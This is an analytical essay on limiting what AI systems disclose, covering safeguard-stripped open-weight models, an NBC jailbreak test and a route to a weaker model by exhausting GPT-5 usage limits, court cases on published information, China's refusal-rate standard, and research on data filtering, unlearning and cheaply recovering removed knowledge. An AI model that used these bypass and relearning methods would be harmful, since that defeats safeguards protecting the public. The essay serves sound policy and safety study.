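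A developer can't undo any of this by withdrawing the model. It can take down its own download page, and a repository such as Hugging Face can delete the copies that it hosts, but people who already have the file keep it and can pass it on. There are a lot of files. WXXI News counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face in May 2026 that people had stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. In the autumn, CBS News gave a figure of more than 29,000 for all repositories there that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards. (The second count is broader, so the two don't give a growth rate.)

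It is hard to establish how much harm stripped models do. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody keeps logs of what people ask a model on their own computer, so there would be little evidence even if they were. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, objects to equating "stripped" with "harmful", because refusals also block useful work.

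### One company's models, open and closed

In October 2025, NBC News used a single jailbreak to ask five OpenAI models for help with explosives and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports that the two open-weight models, oss-20b and oss-120b, gave clear instructions in 243 of 250 attempts (97.2%). GPT-5, then the company's flagship, refused in all 20 attempts.

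The jailbreak also often worked on the two closed models in between, succeeding 93% of the time on o4-mini, an older model that ChatGPT still offered, and 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini. ChatGPT switched users to GPT-5-mini when they reached their usage limit on GPT-5, which for free users was ten messages in five hours. A user who failed to jailbreak GPT-5 could therefore reach a model with a much weaker safeguard by using up that limit, without leaving the website or downloading anything.

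Twenty tests is a small sample: if GPT-5 answered one time in ten, it would still have about a 12% chance of refusing all twenty. The reporters also tried only one jailbreak, so their results reveal little about how GPT-5 would respond to others. They measured whether the models answered, but it is doubtful that the answers were useful. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. She found that many individual steps looked correct but seemed to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

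The NBC test doesn't show that open-weight models in general refuse less than closed ones, because the same jailbreak failed on the latest Llama, which is also open-weight. Tech Against Terrorism's larger test, which CBS News reported in 2026, covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed because they scored below 90 or gave at least one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Open-weight models with their safeguards intact scored about as well as closed ones, while those with safeguards removed failed every time. Both tests record whether a model provides what the user asked for, but not whether the user could do anything with it.

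The models in the NBC test and their particular weaknesses are now old, but the results can still help someone deciding on a restriction today choose what to test. An open-weight model that refuses in its original form still counts as an alternative source, because a copy that doesn't refuse will probably be available within the week.

### Clauses about what rivals release

Some developers' safety rules take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for models that could cause severe harm. Announcing the second version, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this line.

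OpenAI attaches four conditions to the sentence. It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, so version 2 was apparently still in force then. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the sentence may have changed since.

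The third condition is close to a marginal-risk test. If a rival's model already gives an answer to everyone, giving it too may add almost nothing to the total risk, and the condition is easy to meet. So it matters whether the rival's model really is as capable. Kimi K3 arguably fits the clause for cyberattacks, since AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not block exploit development, but it is well behind the leading American models. OpenAI has not treated it as a reason to loosen the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, which still refuses nearly all exploit requests under standard access.

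Google DeepMind's rule is milder. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which an updated post dates to 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025), notes that certain mitigations lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. Google DeepMind writes that adopting them would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". An earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls the security of AI systems a "collective-action problem", in which one developer's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. The framework passage gives a reason to loosen safeguards but does not say that Google DeepMind may loosen them.

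### "Others will answer anyway"

An operator might decide to answer a question because the user can get the answer from a rival, so refusing would protect nobody, annoy customers and block legitimate work. Every rival can reason in the same way. If they all do, they all answer, and each can cite the others as proof that it was right.

A simple model shows when the belief that others will answer anyway can help make itself true. Let B be the value an operator places on keeping an answer from the public, and let c be its loss from the restriction, through lost customers and false refusals. Suppose that one source is as good as another, so the answer stays secret only if every operator refuses. If all the others refuse, refusing is worth B − c to the last operator, compared with answering. If even one answers, refusing is worth −c. So when B is larger than c, there are two stable outcomes, one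 where every operator refuses and one where every operator answers, because no operator gains by switching alone. In the second outcome, the belief that others will answer is correct, but partly because operators acted on it.

The good outcome, in which every operator refuses, is also fragile. If each of ten operators independently has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The model also treats all lapses alike, even though a closed rival can tighten its chatbot later and the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall a release. Once a good enough copy with its safeguards removed is in circulation, "others will answer" is true for that capability, whatever the remaining operators decide.

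The weakest assumption in the model is that one source is as good as another. Sources differ in the time, money and effort they require, and users choose the one that requires the least. Suppose that getting a working answer takes ten minutes with the best chatbot and two days with an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If the chatbot refuses, many casual users will give up and determined users will need two days, even though somebody else "will answer anyway". If the chatbot refuses to explain Log4Shell, however, users can still read CISA's page in five minutes, so the argument for answering holds.

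A single operator can also reply that its refusal delays access to the information. If an open-weight model won't answer until June, refusing in February leaves several months, which are useful if someone is patching vulnerabilities in that time. Both replies are strongest for the operator with the most capable model, because its refusal removes the best source. A company whose model is a year behind the frontier can claim much more plausibly that its own restrictions change nothing, apart from whatever its users would lose by switching to another model.

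Neither reply helps once open-weight models catch up, and for that period people propose rules for the whole industry. In NBC News' report, Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that tracks companies' safety measures, predicts that an equally powerful model without guardrails is inevitable, and he wants an independent regulator. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) opposes banning open models and instead proposes changing how people evaluate and distribute them. According to CBS News, its proposals include independent benchmarks, work before release to make models' safeguards harder to strip, and a ban on stripped models in public repositories.

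Jernite replied on behalf of Hugging Face that some of these recommendations are incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. AISI, which worries about open-weight models more than most, notes that such models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to a special task and rely on it not changing. Some safety research also needs access to the parameters. The developer of a popular stripping tool told NPR that leaving unrestricted models only to the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". He is preparing to keep his tool available even if repositories remove the models that people make with it.

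His preparations suggest that a rule about distribution can make stripped models harder to find but can't remove the copies already in circulation. A rule that applies before release could do more, provided that it covers the developers of the strongest open-weight models. In Epoch's and AISI's comparisons, the open-weight models closest to the frontier are Chinese, so a rule that bound only American companies would not affect them.

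## What courts and regulators have done about information already published

Governments and companies tried to restrain widely known information long before chatbots existed, and judges often had to decide what stopping one source would achieve when there were others. Operators of AI systems now face much the same question. Most of the rulings, however, concern newspapers and websites, which publish the same text to everyone, while a chatbot composes an answer for one user at a time.

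### An article built from scattered sources

In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for The Progressive, an American political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

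In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal district judge Robert Warren barred a magazine from publishing the technical passages of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb until a trial. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same data, but Warren sided with the government, which replied that even public facts can do harm once somebody draws them together. He found that some of the concepts had never been public and that other information had appeared only in scattered places. Morland had needed expertise to pick out what was relevant, and he had to ask the right questions or guess well. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. He thought it could still help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

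This is close to an argument about uplift, and Warren considered the baseline. He noted that only five countries had the bomb about 26 years after the first American one, although the magazine called the information easy to obtain. That is weak evidence that the information was hard to get, because by his own account the other countries might have lacked the industry instead. He had no measurements, only sworn statements from experts who contradicted each other. In the end he compared the two possible mistakes and reasoned that a court could later correct an order that wrongly silenced a magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. Operators reason in much the same way about biological weapons. If the harm is terrible enough, this reasoning can justify almost any restriction, even one that barely changes the odds of that harm.

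The case is a weaker precedent for restricting collections of public facts than it first appears. Because Warren found unpublished concepts in the article, he didn't have to decide whether to block one made entirely from public sources. No higher court reviewed his reasoning. In September 1979, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur that covered much of the same ground, and the government abandoned its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without giving reasons (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine published the article in November (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc*, 2009). It had apparently planned to run it in the May issue, so the restraint delayed publication by about six months.

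### A book that anyone could order by telephone

The British government fought for longer over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former senior officer of the security service MI5. His claims included that MI5 had bugged embassies and plotted against a prime minister. In 1985 the government sued in Australia, where Wright lived, to stop the book. When the Observer and The Guardian reported some of his claims in June 1986, an English judge ordered both newspapers to print nothing more from Wright until a trial.

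An American publisher brought out *Spycatcher* on 14 July 1987. The British government did not sue in the American courts because it was advised that it would lose. The European Court of Human Rights described what followed in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991). American bookshops took telephone orders from Britain. The government could have banned imports but thought a ban would probably not work, so it only kept the book out of British bookshops and public libraries. By October, nearly all of the roughly 715,000 American copies had sold, and publishers had printed about 275,000 more for Canada, Australia and Ireland.

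On 30 July 1987, Britain's highest court voted three to two to keep in place, until the trial, an order barring British newspapers from reporting what was in the memoir *Spycatcher*. Lord Brandon, in the majority, reasoned that the newspapers could publish later if they won, whereas the government could never recover a right to secrecy once they had published. He also hoped to discourage other intelligence officers from writing memoirs. Lord Bridge, dissenting, thought that keeping the British public from information freely available elsewhere was a step towards totalitarian censorship.

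In October 1988, the House of Lords lifted the restraint in its final ruling, *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990). Lord Keith thought that publication abroad had already done all the possible damage, and he said he was not relying on freedom of the press. Lord Goff gave the general rule that a duty of confidence covers information only for as long as it is confidential. Information enters the public domain when it becomes "so generally accessible" that nobody could still regard it as confidential. Secrecy is partly a matter of degree on this definition, so a single leaked copy that does not circulate doesn't end it.

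The Sunday Times, however, had to hand over its profits from its first extract, which it printed two days before the American edition appeared. It argued that the Americans were about to publish anyway. Lord Keith answered that this "will not hold water for a moment", because it would allow two people who had each received the same secret to release one another from the duty to keep it by both agreeing to publish. The newspaper owed nothing for later extracts, because by then the contents were generally available and the newspaper had not made them so.

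So an argument very like "others will answer anyway" failed before the other disclosure happened and succeeded afterwards. An operator should be careful with the parallel, though. The Sunday Times owed a duty because it knew the manuscript came from a breach of confidence, but an AI developer has no such duty about most of what its model learned from the public web.

The European Court of Human Rights later split the dispute at the same point. By fourteen votes to ten, it accepted the restraint of the first year, when the book existed only as a manuscript and outsiders did not know exactly what it contained. It unanimously condemned the restraint after 30 July 1987. The judges accepted that mass publication in the press was different from importing a few copies, but they did not think the difference justified the restraint. They also noted that the government's purpose had changed from protecting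 secrets to protecting MI5's reputation and deterring other authors.

The government thought deterrence was worth the money. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the Attorney General called the lost case "money well spent" because he meant to enforce in future cases what it had established. An operator whose AI system keeps refusing to give information that is already widely available may also have a purpose other than secrecy, such as protecting its reputation. It should then defend the restriction on that ground and count false refusals as a drawback of the restriction.

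### A trade secret on hundreds of websites

The information in the next case got out in days, whereas the information in *Spycatcher* took months. The DVD Copy Control Association licensed a scrambling system that prevented people from copying films on DVD, and licensed manufacturers had to keep it secret. DeCSS, a program that undid the scrambling, appeared online on 6 October 1999. According to Premo (2004), in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner*, the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters in November demanding that websites and their hosts take the program down, and about 25 of the sites disappeared. When the association sued on 27 December, it counted about 93 pages that still carried the program or linked to it (Premo, 2004).

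Programmers who resented the lawsuit spread the code further by handing out disks at the courthouse, printing parts of the code on T-shirts and holding contests for new ways to distribute it. The trial judge nevertheless ordered the defendants, including the programmer Andrew Bunner, to stop posting the program. He worried that refusing to do so would encourage thieves to publish stolen secrets "as quickly as possible and as widely as possible".

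California's supreme court held in 2003 that such an order could be compatible with free speech if trade-secret law justified it. The appeals court then had to decide whether it did, and Premo, writing for that court, found that the evidence did not justify the order. By the time the association sued, the people most interested in the program could already get it, so there was "no secret left to protect". The ruling changed little for the association, which had dropped its case the month before, according to *Court Says Net-Spread DVD Code Isn't Trade Secret* (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

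Premo did not hold that posting information online always ends its secrecy. A secret survives if the posting is so obscure or brief that competitors never learn of it. Even after a secret is out, the original thief may still owe damages, and a court may take away any head start over competitors that someone gained by using the stolen information.

These legal rules apply fairly well to the travel company that has discount rules in its system prompt. If a user posts the discount rules on a small forum and the forum deletes the post that afternoon, the company probably still has a secret, and its chatbot should keep refusing to reveal it. If competitors have read the discount rules, the company may be able to sue whoever leaked them, but the chatbot's refusals no longer protect anything. Speed matters more here than for most disclosure restrictions. A company that takes twelve weeks to go to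 court, as the DVD association did, will probably be too late.

### Public records that are hard to find

Lord Keith left room for an exception in *Spycatcher*, using the example of a duke who reveals the secrets of his marriage to an American newspaper. The duchess might still be entitled to stop an English newspaper from repeating them, because the story could do her fresh harm by reaching people who took a closer interest in her and would otherwise be unlikely to learn of it.

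The US Supreme Court decided a similar question about criminal records. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) compiles police reports from across the country into "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group requested the rap sheets of four brothers named Medico under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Most of what a rap sheet contains has been public at some point, in a police log or a courthouse file.

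In *United States Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FBI. The justices saw a large difference between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a single computerised summary of them. They said the scattered records were in "practical obscurity". Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, explains this as the idea that details can be so hard to find that a person keeps a privacy interest in a collection of them. The Society of American Archivists notes that the rule is categorical, so the privacy interest is always at its strongest and the public interest at its weakest when the subject is a private citizen and the government merely holds the information as a compilation.

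The ruling was unanimous, and the U.S. Department of Justice called it a "strikingly broad victory" in its newsletter article *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989). According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, the FBI released the files of two of the brothers after they died but never released the rap sheet of Charles, the last one living. The local records stayed in the courthouses, where a reporter with enough time could still have put together much of Charles Medico's history. The ruling governs only what the government must hand over, so it doesn't stop a private company from doing the same.

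A rule that protects obscure records shields private citizens from idle curiosity, but it also shields people whom the public has good reason to examine. The journalists wanted the records because the Medicos' company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman, and the court took a narrow view of the public's interest in finding out.

In *Google Spain* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that a private company running a search engine can have a duty to remove links from the results for a person's name, even when the linked pages are lawful. In 1998, a Barcelona newspaper had printed two notices about the auction of a man's property to recover social-security debts, as the authorities required. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The Spanish data-protection authority let the newspaper keep its pages but told Google to remove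 the links. The court reasoned that search results for a name combine facts into a profile of the person that would otherwise be very difficult to put together. The duty does not apply when the public has a strong enough interest in the information, for instance because of the person's role in public life.

Google had to remove the links only from searches for the man's name. The notices remained on the newspaper's website, where a reader who searched by other words could still reach them. In 2019, the same court held that European law doesn't require Google to remove such links from its results worldwide. (The man himself gained very little obscurity, since the case made his old debts famous.)

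### What a chatbot can end

Published information is no longer secret, because one accessible copy is enough for anyone who wants it, but it can remain obscure if finding and connecting the facts takes a lot of work. An AI system that does this work can end the obscurity without revealing any secret facts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman's old conviction, bankruptcy and present address are in three separate public records, and that each takes two hours to find. A former colleague with a grudge might not spend six hours looking. If a chatbot with a search tool can put the records together in two minutes, he probably will ask it, and so will many people who would never have searched an archive. Compared with what is already on the internet, the chatbot's answer contains no new information, but getting it is 180 times faster. An operator that measures its baseline only by whether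 each fact is available will miss this difference.

Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case was also partly about obscurity, since some of the facts were already public and Morland had assembled them. But Morland wanted to print the result, and anyone could then have copied it. A chatbot usually gives its answer to one person. If that person keeps it to himself, the facts remain obscure to everyone else, and refusing the next request still has some value. Restrictions on profiles of private people are therefore more durable than restrictions on a leaked secret, which often fail after a single disclosure. Restrictions on profiles still won't stop someone like the violent former partner in the opening section, who would be willing to spend the six hours.

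### Chatbot answers about named people

European data-protection law now applies to chatbots as well as search engines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever processes personal data to keep it accurate and, in some circumstances, to correct or erase it at the request of the person it describes. These rules also cover personal data that is already public.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI under the GDPR. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him. In March 2025, noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The story included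 his real home town and the correct number of children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and newer versions no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

Both complaints concern statements that the model made up, so there is no source page to correct or to remove from search results. The remedy from *Google Spain* is therefore hard to apply. Google can remove one link and leave the others, but an operator that cannot edit a single fact in a model's parameters may have to stop the system from discussing the person at all, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2024 for a handful of names. That also blocks accurate answers about the person and answers about anyone else with the same name.

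Regulators have also considered whether a model contains personal data before anyone asks it a question. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting a person's data from it, or getting that data by asking questions, is insignificant. The assessment must take into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use. The test again depends on how much effort it takes to get the information. Red-teaming results presumably carry legal weight under this test, since a jailbreak that reliably brings out personal data is evidence that the chance is not insignificant.

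### Song lyrics and the copy inside the model

Copyright does not depend on secrecy, so an operator cannot defend itself by showing that the material was already published. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The lyrics were easy to find online, so ChatGPT added almost nothing to people's access to them. In November 2025, the Munich regional court ruled largely for GEMA. Because simple prompts had produced the lyrics nearly word for word, the court inferred that the model had memorised them. It treated the memorised text as one infringing copy and the text in the answers as another. It also held OpenAI, rather than the user who typed the prompt, responsible for the answers.

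OpenAI appealed, so the point about memorised text is not settled. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model's parameters were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. The two rulings may be compatible, because the Munich court found that OpenAI's model did store the text.

The finding about answers is easier for an operator to comply with than the finding about parameters. A classifier that compares each answer with a list of protected lyrics could stop most long quotations. If the finding about parameters stands, the developer will also have to keep the text out of the model, remove it afterwards or buy a licence. Copyright is the only restriction here for which a licence is an option. GEMA can sell permission to disclose the lyrics, and it would probably rather be paid than have the model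 refuse.

### A required refusal rate

China has set numerical targets for disclosure restrictions. It published its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* as a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommended one, but companies rely on it for the security assessment they need before offering a chatbot to the public.

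The 2024 document set out the test. The company writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that touches on politics. Few other rules about AI systems limit false refusals, and operators elsewhere could use a similar limit for less objectionable purposes.

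Even so, passing shows little about whether the information stays secret. With 300 forbidden questions, a chatbot may answer 15 and still meet the standard. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried 14 differently worded questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who learns which wordings work will do better. The company also writes its own questions, so the refusal rate depends on how hard it makes them.

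These weaknesses matter little for political censorship, because someone who asks once in ordinary words will nearly always be refused and probably won't ask fourteen times. But the same 95% refusal rate would be a poor result for a travel company protecting its discount rules.

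## Removing the knowledge from the model

A chatbot that meets the Chinese standard still contains the information it refuses to disclose. Developers can try to remove that information so that a jailbreak can't extract it, either by filtering the subject out of the training data or by unlearning, which alters the parameters of a trained model.

### Filtering the training data

The most detailed public account of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit laboratory), AISI and the University of Oxford. They wanted language models that knew ordinary science but not a body of biology used as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They worked in five steps, training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data.

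1. They had another language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, which gave them a blocklist of about 6,000 terms.
2. They searched more than 400 million documents for those terms. About nine in ten contained fewer than two and stayed in without further checks.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and flagged those that really were about the subject. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this check and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.
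4. They replaced what they had dropped, so that a filtered model wouldn't do worse simply because it had read less. They repeated some of the remaining text or added documents that the classifier had cleared.
5. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then tested it on the forbidden subject and on others.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The larger burden is the training, which a developer has to repeat from the beginning to restrict a new subject.

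To test knowledge of the forbidden subject, the researchers used biology questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each option separately. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on that version, and did no worse than the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology.

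The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that a misinformed model would be even less useful than an ignorant one. This didn't work and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Anthropic got a smaller effect on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, with one of each pair trained on filtered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. The absolute drop is only 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. At the filtering threshold they chose, tests of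 harmless abilities showed no significant drop.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it filters training data. They compared six kinds of classifier on AI-written documents, and a large model prompted with a description of harmful content scored best. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of the forbidden subject than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the AI-written ones.

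Dropping a whole document discards harmless text when only a sentence or two is forbidden. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford instead hid individual tokens and left the rest of each document in place. They used medicine as the forbidden subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the matching unfiltered model used about one thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered models stayed competent at other sciences but became slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

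Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the models in all these public experiments are tiny by current standards. Companies reveal little about what they do with larger ones. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive". OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. That may partly explain why the model's answers about biological weapons in NBC News' test looked unlikely to work, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without an unfiltered copy to compare.

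### Unlearning and its loss function

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it costs far less than training a new one, and a developer can use it on a subject it decides to restrict after training. The developer needs a forget set of text that covers the restricted subject and a retain set that represents everything the model should still know. Li and colleagues proposed a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which many later studies use as a baseline.

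When a model reads text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, that the later layers work from. RMU changes these activations at one chosen layer. Training adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and the loss in RMU has two terms:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average over tokens t in the forget set of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

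L_retain = average over tokens t in the retain set of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

M_updated(t) is the list of activations for token t in the model being changed, and M_frozen(t) is the list in an untouched copy. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. The symbol u is a fixed random direction, and the number c sets how far to push along it.

The forget term is small when every token of forbidden text produces nearly the same large, meaningless activations, c·u, which give the later layers no usable information. The retain term is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before training. The number α sets the weight of the retain term relative to the forget term. If α were zero, training could scramble the model's activations on all text.

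Li and colleagues ran RMU on three open-weight models. Yi-34B's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions and from 49.7% to 29.0% on the cybersecurity ones, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. In another model, however, RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which nobody had meant to restrict. The retain set probably contributed, because it was general encyclopaedia text, which does little to protect neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues used it because text closer to the forbidden subject tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, since they weren't sure that the benefit would justify the damage.

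An operator that explains how Log4Shell works but blocks exploits would run into this problem immediately. Explanations and exploits share nearly all their vocabulary and most of their ideas, so an unlearning method that can't separate introductory computer security from attack techniques probably can't separate an explanation from an exploit.

### Recovering what a model has unlearned

Li and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge by training simple classifiers to read answers out of the altered model's activations. The classifiers did little better than chance, which suggested that the knowledge was gone. But later in 2024, two studies found that most of it was still there.

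In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tested, including RMU. This result applies to models that had learned the information in their main training and kept their other abilities after unlearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues found that training on as few as five examples nearly restored the performance of a model that had gone through RMU. Five examples can't teach a model a field of biology, so the knowledge must still have been in its parameters. Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge by training on unrelated text.

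*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, describes a case in which researchers brought accuracy on the biology questions back to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning, without changing the model's parameters. According to the survey, they concluded that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as trained refusals do. The survey also reports that unlearning can teach a model to treat words from the forget set as a trigger, so that a harmless question containing one of them gets a worse answer. Models unlearned with RMU tend to produce gibberish when triggered, which is more confusing than a refusal because the user can't tell that a restriction caused it.

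*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that further training on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning. For example, a hospital that trains an open-weight model on its own appointment letters might restore the forbidden knowledge without noticing. Newer methods do somewhat better. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed the return of the unlearned material compared with older methods, but still fell short of a model trained without that material.

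### What it costs to reverse filtering

Filtering withstands retraining better than unlearning does, because a filtered model has to learn the subject rather than regain access to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens about the forbidden subject, more than ten times what the strongest unlearning-style safeguards withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back.

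That result made filtering look like a serious barrier for open-weight models. But in an October 2026 study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, because one of those retraining runs takes only about ten hours on a single high-end chip. Filtering is therefore inexpensive to reverse, even though it is ten times as resistant as unlearning.

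Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiments on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. They trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models became worse at predictions about viral proteins but stayed about as good at the rest. The effect grew with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's models. But retraining on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance and cost at most $79, even for the largest model. The tests measured prediction, not whether anyone could do harm with the models.

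The cost rose with model size, so reversing the filtering of a much larger model might be expensive. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover the filtered knowledge, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. The two teams studied different kinds of model, none near frontier size, so extending either trend very far would be unwise.

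Both price estimates assume that someone already has the right text to retrain on. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that obtaining this text will be the main obstacle. The WMDP tests and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and the paper suggests that collecting good retraining data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. This is plausible for specialised biology but much less so for widely available information, because the more a subject has been written about, the easier it is to collect a few hundred million tokens on it. Maiwald and colleagues didn't count the cost of finding data for their protein models, since most of it was in public databases.

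### Search tools and supplied documents

Pasting a web page into a chatbot takes no skill, unlike retraining a model, and many chatbots now fetch pages themselves. *Deep Ignorance* tested how filtered models perform when given text in this way. For each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, an AI model wrote a question that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts. When given the abstracts, they performed well, as did the unfiltered model.

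Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that no improvement in removal can prevent this. Let M be the original model and M̂ a model from which the developer has perfectly removed some knowledge X. Because language models can learn from material in the prompt, a user can supply context that makes M̂ behave as M would:

M̂(context + question about X) ≈ M(question about X)

At best, removing knowledge of X makes a model equivalent to one that never saw X in training, and even that model can use information about X supplied in its input. The developer therefore still has to check the model's inputs and outputs, which removal was supposed to make unnecessary. *UnUnlearning* offers an argument and illustrations rather than an experiment, but the tests in *Deep Ignorance* support the argument.

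One reply is that the loss is small, because a user who can find the document doesn't need the model. *Deep Ignorance* makes a similar point in a footnote, noting that people could use the search tool directly. This reply is good for plain facts, such as those on CISA's page, but weaker for the sustained help that makes up most of a chatbot's uplift.

It isn't clear how well a filtered model could give such help. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* were easy for anyone with the right abstract, so they tested reading rather than expertise. Diagnosing a failed experiment takes background knowledge that no single page contains, and a model without it might misread the pages it finds. But *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports that on seven of nine general benchmarks, retrieval helped most when models were small or had less training for their size. That study didn't deliberately remove any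 subject from the training data, but it suggests that search can make up for some missing training.

A developer can also make a model worse at using forbidden text that it reads. *Deep Ignorance* added circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on forbidden text. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when given abstracts that contained the answers. No defence withstood retraining combined with the abstracts. A company that keeps its parameters private can prevent the retraining, so using filtering and circuit breaking together is more useful to it than to the developer of an open-weight model. A model with these defences may also produce nonsense when a biologist pastes in her own paper for a summary.

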